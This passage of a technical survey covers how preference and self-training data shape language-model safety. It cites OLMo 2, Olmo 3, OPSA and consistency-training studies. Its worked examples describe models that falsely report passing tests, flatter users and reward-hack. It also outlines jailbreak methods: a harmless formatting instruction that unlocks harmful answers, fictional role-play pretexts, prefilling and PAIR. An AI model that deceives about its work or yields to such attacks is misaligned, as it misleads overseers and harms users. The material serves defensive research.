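$$v_b=\bar a(x,y_1)-\bar a(x,y_0).$$

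Each preference pair $d$, with prompt $x_d$, has a datapoint vector of the same form:

$$v_d=\bar a(x_d,y_w)-\bar a(x_d,y_l).$$

The pair's score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{v_b\cdot v_d}{\lVert v_b\rVert\,\lVert v_d\rVert}.$$

A score near 1 means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in much the same way as the bad response differs from the good one, so training on the pair should strengthen the behaviour. A score near −1 means training on the pair should weaken it. All the activations come from the starting model, even those for text that only the trained model would write.

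Suppose a layer had only two numbers, one for how reassuring a text is and one for how specific it is about results. In the new model, replies that leave out failed tests differ from full reports by (3, −4), so they are more reassuring and less specific. In one old pair, the chosen reply differs from the rejected one by (4, −3). The cosine between the two differences is 24/25, or 0.96, so the pair will probably strengthen the habit of leaving out failed tests. In another pair, the chosen reply is equally reassuring but more specific, with a difference of (0, 5), and the cosine is −0.8.

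*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of this method, found directions for traits such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making things up. A training dataset's position along such a direction correlated strongly with how much the trait changed after fine-tuning. For SFT, the paper measured this position by comparing each response in the dataset with the one the model would have given itself. The DPO version compares the chosen response with the rejected one, so it leaves out what the current model would write. An old pair in which a half-truth was chosen over a lie will point away from deception even if the current model is already more honest than both responses.

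### A harmful habit in OLMo 2

The fullest test of the method used OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Ai2 publishes its training data and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can change the data and train the model again. The DPO dataset that Xiao and Aranguri used has 378,341 pairs. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the responses came from a pool of 20 models and from development versions of OLMo 2 itself. Ai2 included the OLMo 2 samples because it had found in *Tulu 3* (2024) that adding some on-policy responses gave better results than using other models' responses alone. GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, but not for harm. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen response, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected response.

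Xiao and Aranguri computed behaviour vectors for a sample of real user prompts, compared each with a sample of datapoint vectors, and grouped the results, without choosing a particular fault to look for beforehand. Some groups showed harmless changes, such as more bold headings and longer replies to "hello". One contained harmful requests with detailed instructions, which the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards.

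The trigger was a harmless formatting instruction. When a phrase such as "no more than 50 words" followed a harmful request, the 7-billion-parameter model gave a harmful response 7.6% of the time. Without the phrase it almost always refused, and before DPO it almost always refused either way. With the phrase, the 32-billion-parameter model gave a harmful response 25% of the time. Ai2's own safety score for the smaller model, an average over several tests, fell only from 94.6 to 93.7 during DPO, so it barely reflected the problem.

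To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors of 150 prompts that set off the fault. They first checked that this average captured the fault by adding twice the vector to the activations of the model before DPO. This raised harmful responses from zero to 29% when a formatting instruction was present, but had little effect without one.

They then ranked all 378,341 pairs, removed the top-ranked ones or reversed their labels, and repeated the DPO training from the same starting point. For comparison, they ranked the pairs with LESS gradients and with a language model that rated how much more toxic the chosen response was than the rejected one. The table gives the rate of harmful responses on 120 test prompts, with 100 samples per prompt.

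| Ranking method | Cost of ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| LESS gradients | \$320 | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% |
| Toxicity judge | \$500 | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Activations | \$30 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest activation scores cut the harmful rate by about 63%, and reversing them cut it by 78%. The activation method cost less than a tenth as much as the gradient method or the judge, but its advantage in accuracy is less clear. The other two methods did better when only 3,000 pairs were removed, and the lowest harmful rate each method reached by filtering was between 2.9% and 3.5%. Removing random pairs should change the rate very little, but three such runs ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, so differences of half a point between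 methods may be due to chance. The error bars cover variation between test prompts, but not between training runs.

Reversing labels also lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 72.5% to 68.2% and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 6.8% to 11.2%. Reversing the labels on 30,000 random pairs did similar damage, probably because most of those pairs had been labelled correctly. Removing pairs instead left mathematics accuracy unaffected and raised refusals of harmless prompts only to 9.2%.

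The ranking can also identify which models supplied the harmful responses. Xiao and Aranguri counted how often each model's chosen responses appeared among the top 3,000 pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from the four most over-represented models. When they scored each pair by its closest match among the 150 behaviour vectors, this reduced the harmful rate to 1.2%, the lowest in the study. However, those four models had written the chosen responses in about a quarter of the dataset, compared with less than a tenth for the four identified using the toxicity judge. Xiao and Aranguri did not test removing four other models with a similar share of the dataset, so part of the improvement may come from training on far fewer pairs.

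#### Wrong labels or other models' words

In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. GPT-4o's criteria probably explain this, since a refusal scores badly on helpfulness and instruction-following. The labels may have been accurate by those criteria but wrong for safety, though for some pairs even that is debatable. In one highly ranked pair, a user asks for a medieval British insult aimed at someone called Tobi. The chosen response compares Tobi to a turnip, and many reviewers would prefer that to a refusal.

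The label reversals are the best evidence about the cause. Reversing the labels on the chosen pairs lowered the harmful rate more than when Xiao and Aranguri removed those pairs, even though every response and its author stayed the same. If the damage had come simply from training on other models' words, reversing the labels should not have helped. Reversing random pairs also lowered the rate, to 5.0%, so part of the improvement came from weakening the training as a whole. Reversing the chosen pairs lowered it further, to 1.7%, so the choice of pairs also mattered.

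The source of the responses still mattered indirectly. OLMo 2 almost always refused these requests before DPO, so if it had written both responses, most pairs would have contained two refusals and GPT-4o would rarely have had a compliant response to prefer. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, pairs of refusals made models refuse less. Who wrote the responses may also matter when no label is wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a habit of agreeing with users can pass to a model through neutral preference data.

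### Predicting the effects of Dolci on Olmo 3

For the next generation, Ai2 built a new preference dataset called Dolci. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three kinds of pair in the version for its chat models, which has 259,922 prompts:

- Pairs that follow the delta learning hypothesis take the chosen response from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen model with 0.6 billion. Nobody judges the responses.
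- In judged pairs, a GPT model scores responses from several models. Ai2 made sure that weak models were always included and used the worst response as the rejected one, because pairs of uniformly good responses had brought no improvement.
- Another 10,000 prompts are conversations with several turns. The two responses differ only in the last turn, and again come from a stronger and a weaker model.

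About a tenth of the prompts came from safety datasets. The rule for the unjudged pairs is risky on these prompts because it marks compliance as the preferred behaviour whenever the large model complies with a harmful request and the small one refuses.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Goodfire, tried to predict the effects of DPO on Dolci before running it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as religious language or a refusal. Because single features can be very narrow, the team grouped those that tend to be active together.

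For a group of features $R$ and a preference pair $i$, they computed

$$u_i=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{g\in R}\big(\mathbf{1}[c_{i,g}>\tau]-\mathbf{1}[r_{i,g}>\tau]\big),$$

where $c_{i,g}$ and $r_{i,g}$ measure how often feature $g$ is active in the chosen and rejected responses, and $\tau$ is a small threshold. If three of a group's four features pass the threshold in the chosen response and one does in the rejected response, $u_i$ is 0.5. They then sorted the pairs into clusters by subject and compared the average of $u_i$ inside each cluster with the average outside it. This subtraction removes differences that run through the whole dataset. For example, chosen responses tend to be longer, so they activate more features of every kind.

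#### How good the predictions were

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Ai2's SFT data and then on Dolci. They sampled responses before and after DPO and measured how much each group of features had changed. The predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation between groups ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, so DPO may barely change the model's responses to them.

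An $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive, but it measures agreement across groups of features, many of which concern style, on test prompts that came from Dolci itself. It does not mean that the method can predict 90% of new faults. A developer worried about one rare form of deception needs a prediction about that behaviour on unfamiliar prompts, which is closer to the harder task.

One prediction was that the model would become more willing to answer harmful requests. It did, as did three other models with up to 70 billion parameters, including two versions of Olmo 3. Before DPO, all four refused both harmful and harmless requests more often. DPO therefore seems to have weakened refusal in general, which made the models more useful for harmless requests but less safe for harmful ones.

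Goodfire's summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes some of the pairs behind this. Many of the prompts used fiction as an excuse. One describes an imaginary world without ethics and asks the model to play a rogue AI that must find a dealer in some substance. The chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. Before DPO, a model refused to help a supposed novelist describe an illegally modified gun, but after DPO it tried to comply.

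Xiao and Aranguri had found a similar pattern when they tried their method on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. On a cluster of harmful role-playing prompts, the rate of harmful responses rose from 39.3% before DPO to 70.0% after it. They tested prompts from a cluster that had already shown the change, so these figures do not apply to harmful requests in general.

| Ai2's safety score | Before DPO | After DPO |
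|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 89.5 | 89.9 |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | 92.1 | 88.9 |

These scores from *Olmo 3* show a loss in the larger model but not in the smaller one, although both outside teams found a loss in the smaller model. A developer who relied on the overall score would have missed that loss.

#### Preventing the change

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways of keeping the capability gains from Dolci without the loss of refusals. The most reliable was to change the reward. If $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly a response shows an unwanted concept, training uses

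$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

in place of the original reward $r$. In DPO, the correction applies to the log-ratios that serve as rewards. The preference for the chosen response then no longer gives the model a reason to learn the concept. A larger $\lambda$ can push in the opposite direction, so the developer can make a model refuse harmful requests more often than it did before DPO. Across the four models, this was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, and the models kept much of their gain in capability.

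Removing the suspect pairs also helped, but it can only stop a model from learning something. Training under a prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour, which is closely related to recontextualization, gave no consistent improvement here. Shifting the activations during training made matters worse at first. When the team pushed the model towards refusal while training it on compliant chosen responses, the refusal direction lost some of its effect on the model, perhaps because the model had learned to work around the push. Applying the shift to the rejected responses worked better.

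The predictions also revealed faults that no one would have thought to test for. After DPO, Llama praised users who sent it nonsensical physics theories, although its general sycophancy hardly changed. It gave more links when asked about sensitive subjects, and almost all of them were invented. It also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters break wind in a pond and kill the fish. In Dolci, the chosen responses to such requests contained the scene, and the rejected ones were polite refusals.

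These narrower faults were harder to fix. The interventions reduced them on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. Questionable fan fiction persisted even when the team removed the matching DPO examples. The SFT data contained a much larger cluster of similar examples, so the model had already learned the behaviour before DPO began. A developer who checks only the preference pairs could miss a fault learned earlier in training.

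Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it has built the method into Silico, a platform it offers to model developers. Aranguri, who co-wrote the OLMo 2 study, also works at Goodfire. In its own account of the work on Dolci, Ai2 (2026) agrees that preference training made Olmo more willing to answer harmful requests and that some of the pairs rewarded compliance. However, the account describes Goodfire's experiments rather than a replication of them.

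### Where Olmo 3's values changed

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, provides more independent support. They measured which values the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 favoured at each stage of training. The model came to favour safety-related values more during SFT and less during DPO.

Sun, Conmy and Engels also predicted the changes during DPO without training the model. For each value, they found a direction in the model's activations, then measured how far the differences between chosen and rejected responses pointed along it. The predicted and actual changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 means that two lists are in the same order. They warn that most of the change came from the model refusing less often, so their method had probably detected that one shift rather than many separate changes in values.

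A longer write-up of the research covers more models and datasets, and includes a case relevant to old transcripts where this check failed. The researchers trained Olmo 3 with DPO on the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF, which contain responses from an older, weaker assistant. The chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones, so the activation differences pointed towards safety, but the model became less safe. The researchers attribute this to the chosen responses still being much less safe than what Olmo would have written itself.

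This perhaps comes closest to directly demonstrating the argument about old transcripts. However, the researchers measured changes in values, not the rate of harmful responses, and likelihood displacement could also explain the result. Morimura and colleagues saw the opposite result on harmlessness data from the same source, but their model had written most of the responses itself.

A developer can reduce this risk by also comparing the activations for the chosen reply with those for the new model's own reply, as *Persona Vectors* does for SFT. If the two comparisons point in opposite directions, the pair needs a short training run.

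In the same research, averages over 1% of a dataset gave much the same predictions as averages over all of it, so the check can take very little compute. But a positive average means little by itself, because directions for quite different values share a large common component, and almost any dataset might point along it. The researchers therefore compared values with one another. The developer could likewise check whether the transcripts point unusually strongly towards deception compared with several unrelated traits.

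The size of the change also depended on the starting model, so the direction of a pair is a poor predictor of the strength of its effect. When the researchers reversed the labels on a set of Olmo's DPO pairs, the differences between responses stayed the same size, but the model's values changed more. Olmo was apparently easier to push towards refusal, which SFT had already taught it, than away from it.

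### When removing the worst examples does nothing

Removing the examples that most resemble a behaviour may not prevent it. Rosser and Lee, in a project that Engels also supervised, tried removing such examples from SFT data for Olmo 3. Starting with the model before any SFT, they trained a small adapter on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the dataset. They chose seven behaviours that appeared after this training, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

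For most behaviours, removing the highest-ranked examples worked no better than removing the same number at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", but removing the top 10% did not make the model say it less often. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce the share of responses that used bold. Refusal was the main exception. Removing the examples that a simple classifier or a language model ranked highest made the model refuse less, and adding such examples to a model trained only on coding problems made it refuse more.

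The ranking methods did have some use. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then removed the half that each method ranked highest.

| Method used to choose 6,000 examples | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None removed | 18.7% |
| Random | 13.9% |
| Gradients | 12.2% |
| Activation differences | 6.1% |
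| Classifier trained on activations | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.0% |

The judge did best in this experiment, where the fault was bad financial advice, which is easy to recognise in the text. The activation-based method gave the lowest harmful rate in the OLMo 2 study, where the pairs that weakened the model's refusals were harder to spot because many looked like ordinary instruction-following. A developer's choice of method should therefore depend on whether a reader can see the fault in the text.

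Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of the other behaviours before SFT, as part of a general assistant character picked up from earlier training data, and that almost any chat data would bring them out. In support of this, all seven behaviours except refusal also appeared, to varying degrees, when they trained the model only on coding or reasoning problems. When they repeated the experiment on an earlier checkpoint that had seen less assistant-like text, filtering worked somewhat better.

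This helps reconcile their result with the two DPO studies. The successful filtering in OLMo 2 and the clearest results on Dolci concerned refusal, the same behaviour that Rosser and Lee could remove. Preference pairs also make the cause easier to isolate, because the two responses answer the same prompt and differ mainly in what the label rewards. An SFT example has no second response to compare, so a ranking can pick out features of the text that have little to do with the behaviour. The small adapter and the 1% sample may also have affected the result, since full SFT could teach habits that this shorter training only brought out.

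It is unclear which group deception belongs to. If the new model learns a particular form of it from last year's transcripts, removing or reversing the worst pairs should help. If the model acquired the habit in pre-training, any further training might bring it out, and cleaner transcripts would make little difference. The developer can test this by retraining twice, once without the highest-ranked pairs and once without an equal number chosen at random. Without the random comparison, the developer could credit the removal of the highest-ranked pairs for an improvement that came from training on less data.

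## Whether fresh samples from the current model solve the problem

A developer who distrusts the old replies can instead train on fresh answers from the new model. Every update then acts on responses the model actually produces. This alone does not guarantee that the updates make the model safer, since Razin and colleagues' models became less safe while training on their own refusals. Even so, fresh samples gave better results in several safety experiments from 2026, some by a wide margin.

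### When freshness matters

Tajwar and colleagues made the general case for fresh samples in 2024, partly with artificial tasks that rewarded responses for their length. In one task, the shortest response was best, but the starting model seldom wrote very short ones. In another, the best length was the average length in the data, which the model already tended to produce. They trained with PPO, sampling from 64 to 256 responses at a time and using 64 for each update. With larger samples, the later updates used responses generated before the earlier updates had changed the model.

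Fresher samples sped up learning in the first task but made hardly any difference in the second. The advantage was largest when the starting model rarely gave short responses and the preference data was also unlike its output. Freshness therefore seems to matter most when training has to change a model's behaviour a lot.

This appears to conflict with the earlier point that a model learns little from rewards for something it almost never does. The explanation is probably that a model can shorten its responses gradually, since each new set of samples includes some responses that are shorter than before. A model that always claims its tests passed may have no similar small steps towards an honest report.

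### How on-policy self-distillation works

Much of the recent safety work avoids this difficulty by giving the model a target at every token instead of a score for the whole response. In on-policy self-distillation, the target comes from a copy of the same model:

1. The developer freezes a copy of the model. Researchers call the copy the teacher and the model in training the student.
2. The student answers a prompt without any special guidance.
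3. The teacher reads the same prompt and the student's answer, with safety guidance added in front. For each position in the answer, it gives its own probabilities for the next token.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at each position.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

If $c$ is the guidance and $\pi_T$ is the frozen teacher, the loss is

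$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

At each position, the push on the logit of token $i$ is $\pi_T(i)-\pi_\theta(i)$. This is the SFT push from earlier, with the teacher's probability in place of the token's frequency in a dataset. Suppose the student has run some software tests, two of which failed, and is about to write the first word of its report. It gives "All" (as in "All tests passed") a probability of 30% and "Two" 60%. The teacher, which has guidance to report completely and honestly, gives them 5% and 90%. The update pushes "All" down by 0.25, "Two" up by 0.30, and the remaining words down by 0.05 in total.

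The method thus applies an error-correcting update to text the current model writes. Where student and teacher agree, the update is zero, which should help preserve the model's other abilities. The target is also the model's own behaviour under good guidance, so it is less likely than last year's half-truths to be worse than what the model does now, though it still can be if the guidance does not work.

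#### OPSA against training on stored answers

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used this method to make reasoning models refuse harmful requests. The safety tax is the loss of reasoning ability that often follows safety training. In their version, OPSA, the teacher is guided to refuse harmful requests and help with harmless ones.

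To choose the guidance, the researchers wrote 30 candidates and measured each one's teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests on which the guidance turns the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained three models with three candidates each. The candidates' flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, guidance with a higher flip rate left the student less harmful. With only three candidates per model, though, there was a one-in-six chance of getting this order by luck in each model.

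The main baseline was ThinkSafe, which also uses the model's own answers. The model writes them once, while instructed to refuse harmful requests. A filter removes the unsafe ones, and ordinary SFT then trains the model on the rest without the instruction. Both methods drew their prompts from the same source.

| Model | Harmful responses (ThinkSafe / OPSA) | Refusals of harmless requests (ThinkSafe / OPSA) | Reasoning score (before training / ThinkSafe / OPSA) |
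|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 19.0% / 15.4% | 14.8% / 6.4% | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.8% / 3.9% | 4.6% / 11.9% | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% / 1.9% | 8.1% / 6.2% | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 42.0% / 32.3% | 13.9% / 6.3% | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 10.0% / 8.8% | 8.0% / 4.1% | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

OPSA had the higher reasoning score in all five models and produced fewer harmful responses in four. SFT on answers from an outside 70-billion-parameter model did worse than both on average. For Qwen3-1.7B, part of OPSA's safety gain came with more needless refusals.

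These figures do not isolate the effect of fresh samples. ThinkSafe trains on the single token written at each position, while OPSA trains on the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. OPSA also uses guidance that Fu and colleagues found through a search. Some of its advantage may come from the richer target or the better guidance. A fairer test would train the student on the same teacher's probabilities for stored answers.

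OPSA helped most against prefilling, an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's response. On R1-Distill-1.5B, the average success rate of these attacks was 14.3% after ThinkSafe and 3.6% after OPSA. This is consistent with the updates being concentrated in the first ten tokens, where student and teacher differed most and where a model starts to comply or refuse. Against PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly rewrites its prompt based on the target's answers, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. Deception may also differ from refusal in where the important tokens fall, because a false sentence can come hundreds of tokens into a report.

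#### On-policy consistency training

Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way on two versions of a prompt. One version might be a plain exam question and the other the same question with "THE ANSWER IS C" added, where C is wrong. In the usual method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model answers the plain version once, and SFT then trains it to give that answer to the altered version.

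Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, replaced the stored answers with self-distillation. The student answers the altered prompt, and a frozen copy that sees only the plain prompt scores each token $y_t$ by

$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid \tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered prompt and $x$ the plain one. Training lowers the average of $\delta_t$. If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 5%, then $\delta_t$ is 1.39 and the token becomes less likely. The update looks like reinforcement, with $-\delta_t$ as the score, but the score disappears as the two models come to agree.

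In a test of sycophancy with 6,000 new questions, three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters gave the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after on-policy training.

For jailbreaks, the teacher saw a harmful request stated directly, which the model already refused, while the student saw it disguised, for example as a film script. Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of new jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a separate model to attack each defended one. These attacks succeeded on 12% of harmful requests against Qwen3-4B after BCT and on none after on-policy training. The figures for Qwen3-8B were 4% and 1%. BCT's average defence rate is about 95% in the results section but 87% in the abstract, so the size of on-policy training's advantage is uncertain.

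The difference in general ability was larger. After sycophancy training, SFT cut gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on three general benchmarks by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept it within about 7 points of its original accuracy. After jailbreak training with BCT, the same model scored below 10% on all three. A drop this severe may mean that the SFT settings did not suit that model, though on-policy training also matched or beat SFT on the other models. Han and colleagues did not compare their method with DPO, which a developer with old preference pairs would otherwise use.

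### Passing safety from one model to another

The teacher can be a different model from the student. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used SafeLM-1.7B, a small model whose makers had built safety into its pre-training by rewriting or reframing harmful web pages. SafeLM stays safe when someone later fine-tunes it on other data, but it is weak at general tasks. They wanted to transfer this resilience to a more capable student, SmolLM2-1.7B.

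This experiment is closer to the fairer test. In the on-policy version, the student generates the responses and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities for them. In the off-policy version, the same teacher generates both the responses and the probabilities. Shang and colleagues also trained all the students on ordinary instruction and safety data. They measured how often each model answered harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school mathematics problems, and measured again.

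| Model | Harmful answers before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
| Student, on-policy, ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1 |
| Student, off-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5 |
| Student, on-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |
| SafeLM after the same safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |

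The off-policy student was as safe as the on-policy one until the mathematics training, so a developer who tested the models straight after safety training would have missed the later difference. On-policy training with an ordinary teacher did no better than no teacher at all, so fresh responses were not enough without a teacher that had something useful to teach.

The two versions also used opposite directions of the KL divergence, which may account for some of the difference. The off-policy version penalised the student for assigning low probability to responses that were likely under the teacher, and the on-policy version penalised it for producing responses that were unlikely under the teacher.

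Safety transferred less completely to larger models from another family. After the mathematics training, Llama-3.2-3B answered 11.6% of harmful requests, compared with 18.7% after ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 11.9% and 16.7%. The mathematics training had no real advantage over ordinary safety training when unsafe examples made up 20% or more of the later fine-tuning data. At 10%, the SmolLM2 student gave harmful answers to 51.0% of a separate set of test questions, compared with 57.4% after ordinary safety training.

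### When the model has little to correct

All these methods depend on the student reaching situations where it disagrees with the teacher. Suppose the student would start a false claim about its tests 2% of the time and the guided teacher would do so 0.1% of the time. The training push on that opening is then about −0.02. If the student would start the claim only once in 100,000 reports, the push is at most 0.00001 in size, and the student will almost never write the rest of the lie for the teacher to correct, so training can leave the fault practically unchanged.

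The teacher flip rate has the same problem. It counts only prompts on which the model misbehaves without guidance, so if that happens on 2% of prompts, even perfect guidance has a flip rate of 2%. The developer then needs a very large set of prompts to tell good guidance from bad. Likewise, OPSA's overall safety score, which combines harmful responses with needless refusals, was 5.5 points better than ThinkSafe's in the smallest Qwen model but only 0.3 points better in the largest, which was already very safe after ThinkSafe.

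This is a good reason to keep last year's transcripts. An earlier model went wrong on their prompts, and the new model may fail on those prompts more often than on ordinary requests. The old lies also give reviewers and judge models specific faults to look for. The developer can use the transcripts in both ways without training the new model on the old replies.

#### The stage of training

A model's own answers can also be too poor or too similar to teach it anything. In the earlier comparison, Sun and colleagues found that Zephyr learned more from a dataset's answers at first and from its own answers later, so they divided preference training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, a model benefits from varied answers that show it what people prefer. In the second, preference fine-tuning, it benefits more from good answers close to its best.

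One study trained Zephyr on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better but less varied than those in a dataset drawn from many models. In the first round of training, Llama's answers raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, while the dataset's raised it by 12.7. After Zephyr had trained once on the dataset, Llama's answers added 8.6 points, far more than a second round on the dataset did. Llama's answers were off-policy both times, so whether data come from the current model cannot fully explain these differences. Zephyr's own new answers still gave the best results in the second round.

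Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, stayed in the first stage throughout. One round of training on its own answers cut its win rate from 5.8% to 4.2%, while training on the dataset's answers raised it slightly to 6.0%.

A preference model determines a model's stage by comparing the model's own answers with the stored ones. If the model's own answers win more than half the comparisons (a score above 0.5), the model should train on them. Sun and colleagues describe the score inconsistently, but their procedure and results fit this reading. Before training, the scores were 0.62 for Llama-3, 0.40 for Zephyr and 0.23 for Phi-2, and the test correctly predicted the better source of answers for all three. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers, when the score was 0.58 but the stored answers still helped more.

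All of this concerns general quality. A capable new model is probably past the first stage there, but it could still be at an early stage for one kind of honesty. If it never volunteers that a test failed, sampling more of its own reports will not produce an example of that disclosure, but a reviewer's frank report from last year might contain one.

### When the model's own answers carry the fault

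Self-training can strengthen a fault the model already has. Africa and Mani (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They fine-tuned open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 misaligned models, each with one of four faults. They then applied seven consistency-training methods in about 600 runs.

Two of the methods, BCT and activation consistency training (ACT), use paired prompts. ACT trains the model so that its activations on the altered prompt match those on the plain one. The other five methods train the model on new answers it generates. For example, they select the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, keep answers that agree across formats, or have the model improve its own draft.

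| Fault | Runs in which it decreased, all methods | Average change with ACT | Average change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in data | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

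The sycophantic models had learned to agree with users' arithmetic even when it was wrong, and consistency training made this worse in three-quarters of runs. Africa and Mani suspect that consistency training amplifies a fault when it is the same from one answer to the next. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, which consistency training tends to cancel out. They did not test deception, but they expect it to be similar across answers, in which case it could grow as sycophancy did.

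BCT made sycophancy worse in Africa and Mani's experiment but reduced it in Han and colleagues', probably because the models behaved differently on the plain prompt. Han and colleagues started from ordinary models, which usually answered the plain question properly, so copying that answer was an improvement. Africa and Mani's models were often sycophantic on the plain prompt too. A frozen teacher would have the same weakness. If the new model omits failed tests even when given guidance to report completely, self-distillation has no honest behaviour to copy.

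#### Whether selection is to blame

Choosing the highest-scoring of a model's answers can amplify a fault if the score favours it. Suppose 20% of answers flatter the user. If the score always ranks flattering answers above honest ones, the highest-scoring of three answers will be flattering 49% of the time, compared with 0.8% if it always ranks honest answers higher.

Africa and Mani proved the general version of this but found that it did not explain most of their results, because a higher-scoring answer was usually only slightly more or less likely to show the fault. Training on one unselected answer per prompt, generated by taking the most likely token at each step, also reduced reward hacking, by 7.1 points on average. Unlike the other methods, it did not increase sycophancy, which changed by −0.7 points. Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points when the model trained on answers selected as its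 most probable and by 7.8 when it trained on its own revised drafts. Self-training alone was therefore fairly harmless for sycophancy, and the added selection or revision seems to have caused the increase. Sycophancy also rose when an external reward model chose the answers.

Developers of ordinary assistants may face less of this risk. On average, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the Llama models without instruction training and lowered it by 0.2 points in those with it. But willingness to answer harmful requests rose from an average of 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs. None of the methods drew new samples during training, so the results apply directly only to training on a fixed set of a model's own answers, not to OPSA or on-policy consistency training.

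### Combining old data with new samples

Several methods let a developer keep part of last year's transcripts and replace the part most likely to do harm.

#### Keeping the prompt and replacing the answer

The simplest change is to keep the old prompt and sample a new chosen answer from the current model. This removes the risk that the chosen answer is worse than what the model would write now, provided a judge can recognise an honest answer. In the earlier example with three replies, preferring the honest answer to the old lie raised honest answers from 90% to 94%. But the old lie may still be very unlikely under the new model, so penalising it can shift probability to other faulty answers. Also replacing the rejected answer reduces that risk, but then both answers may be good, as in the failed refusal training.

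In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) took both the chosen and rejected answers from the model in training. The model wrote 50 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. One scoring model rated the answers for helpfulness and another for harm. The chosen answer was both safe and helpful, and the rejected answer was the most harmful. The researchers dropped prompts that had no safe answers. If no answer was harmful, they rejected one of the less helpful safe answers, which could be a short refusal.

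| Model | Harmful answers with the dataset's pairs | With new pairs | The same two models after further ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% / 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% / 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% / 71.3% |

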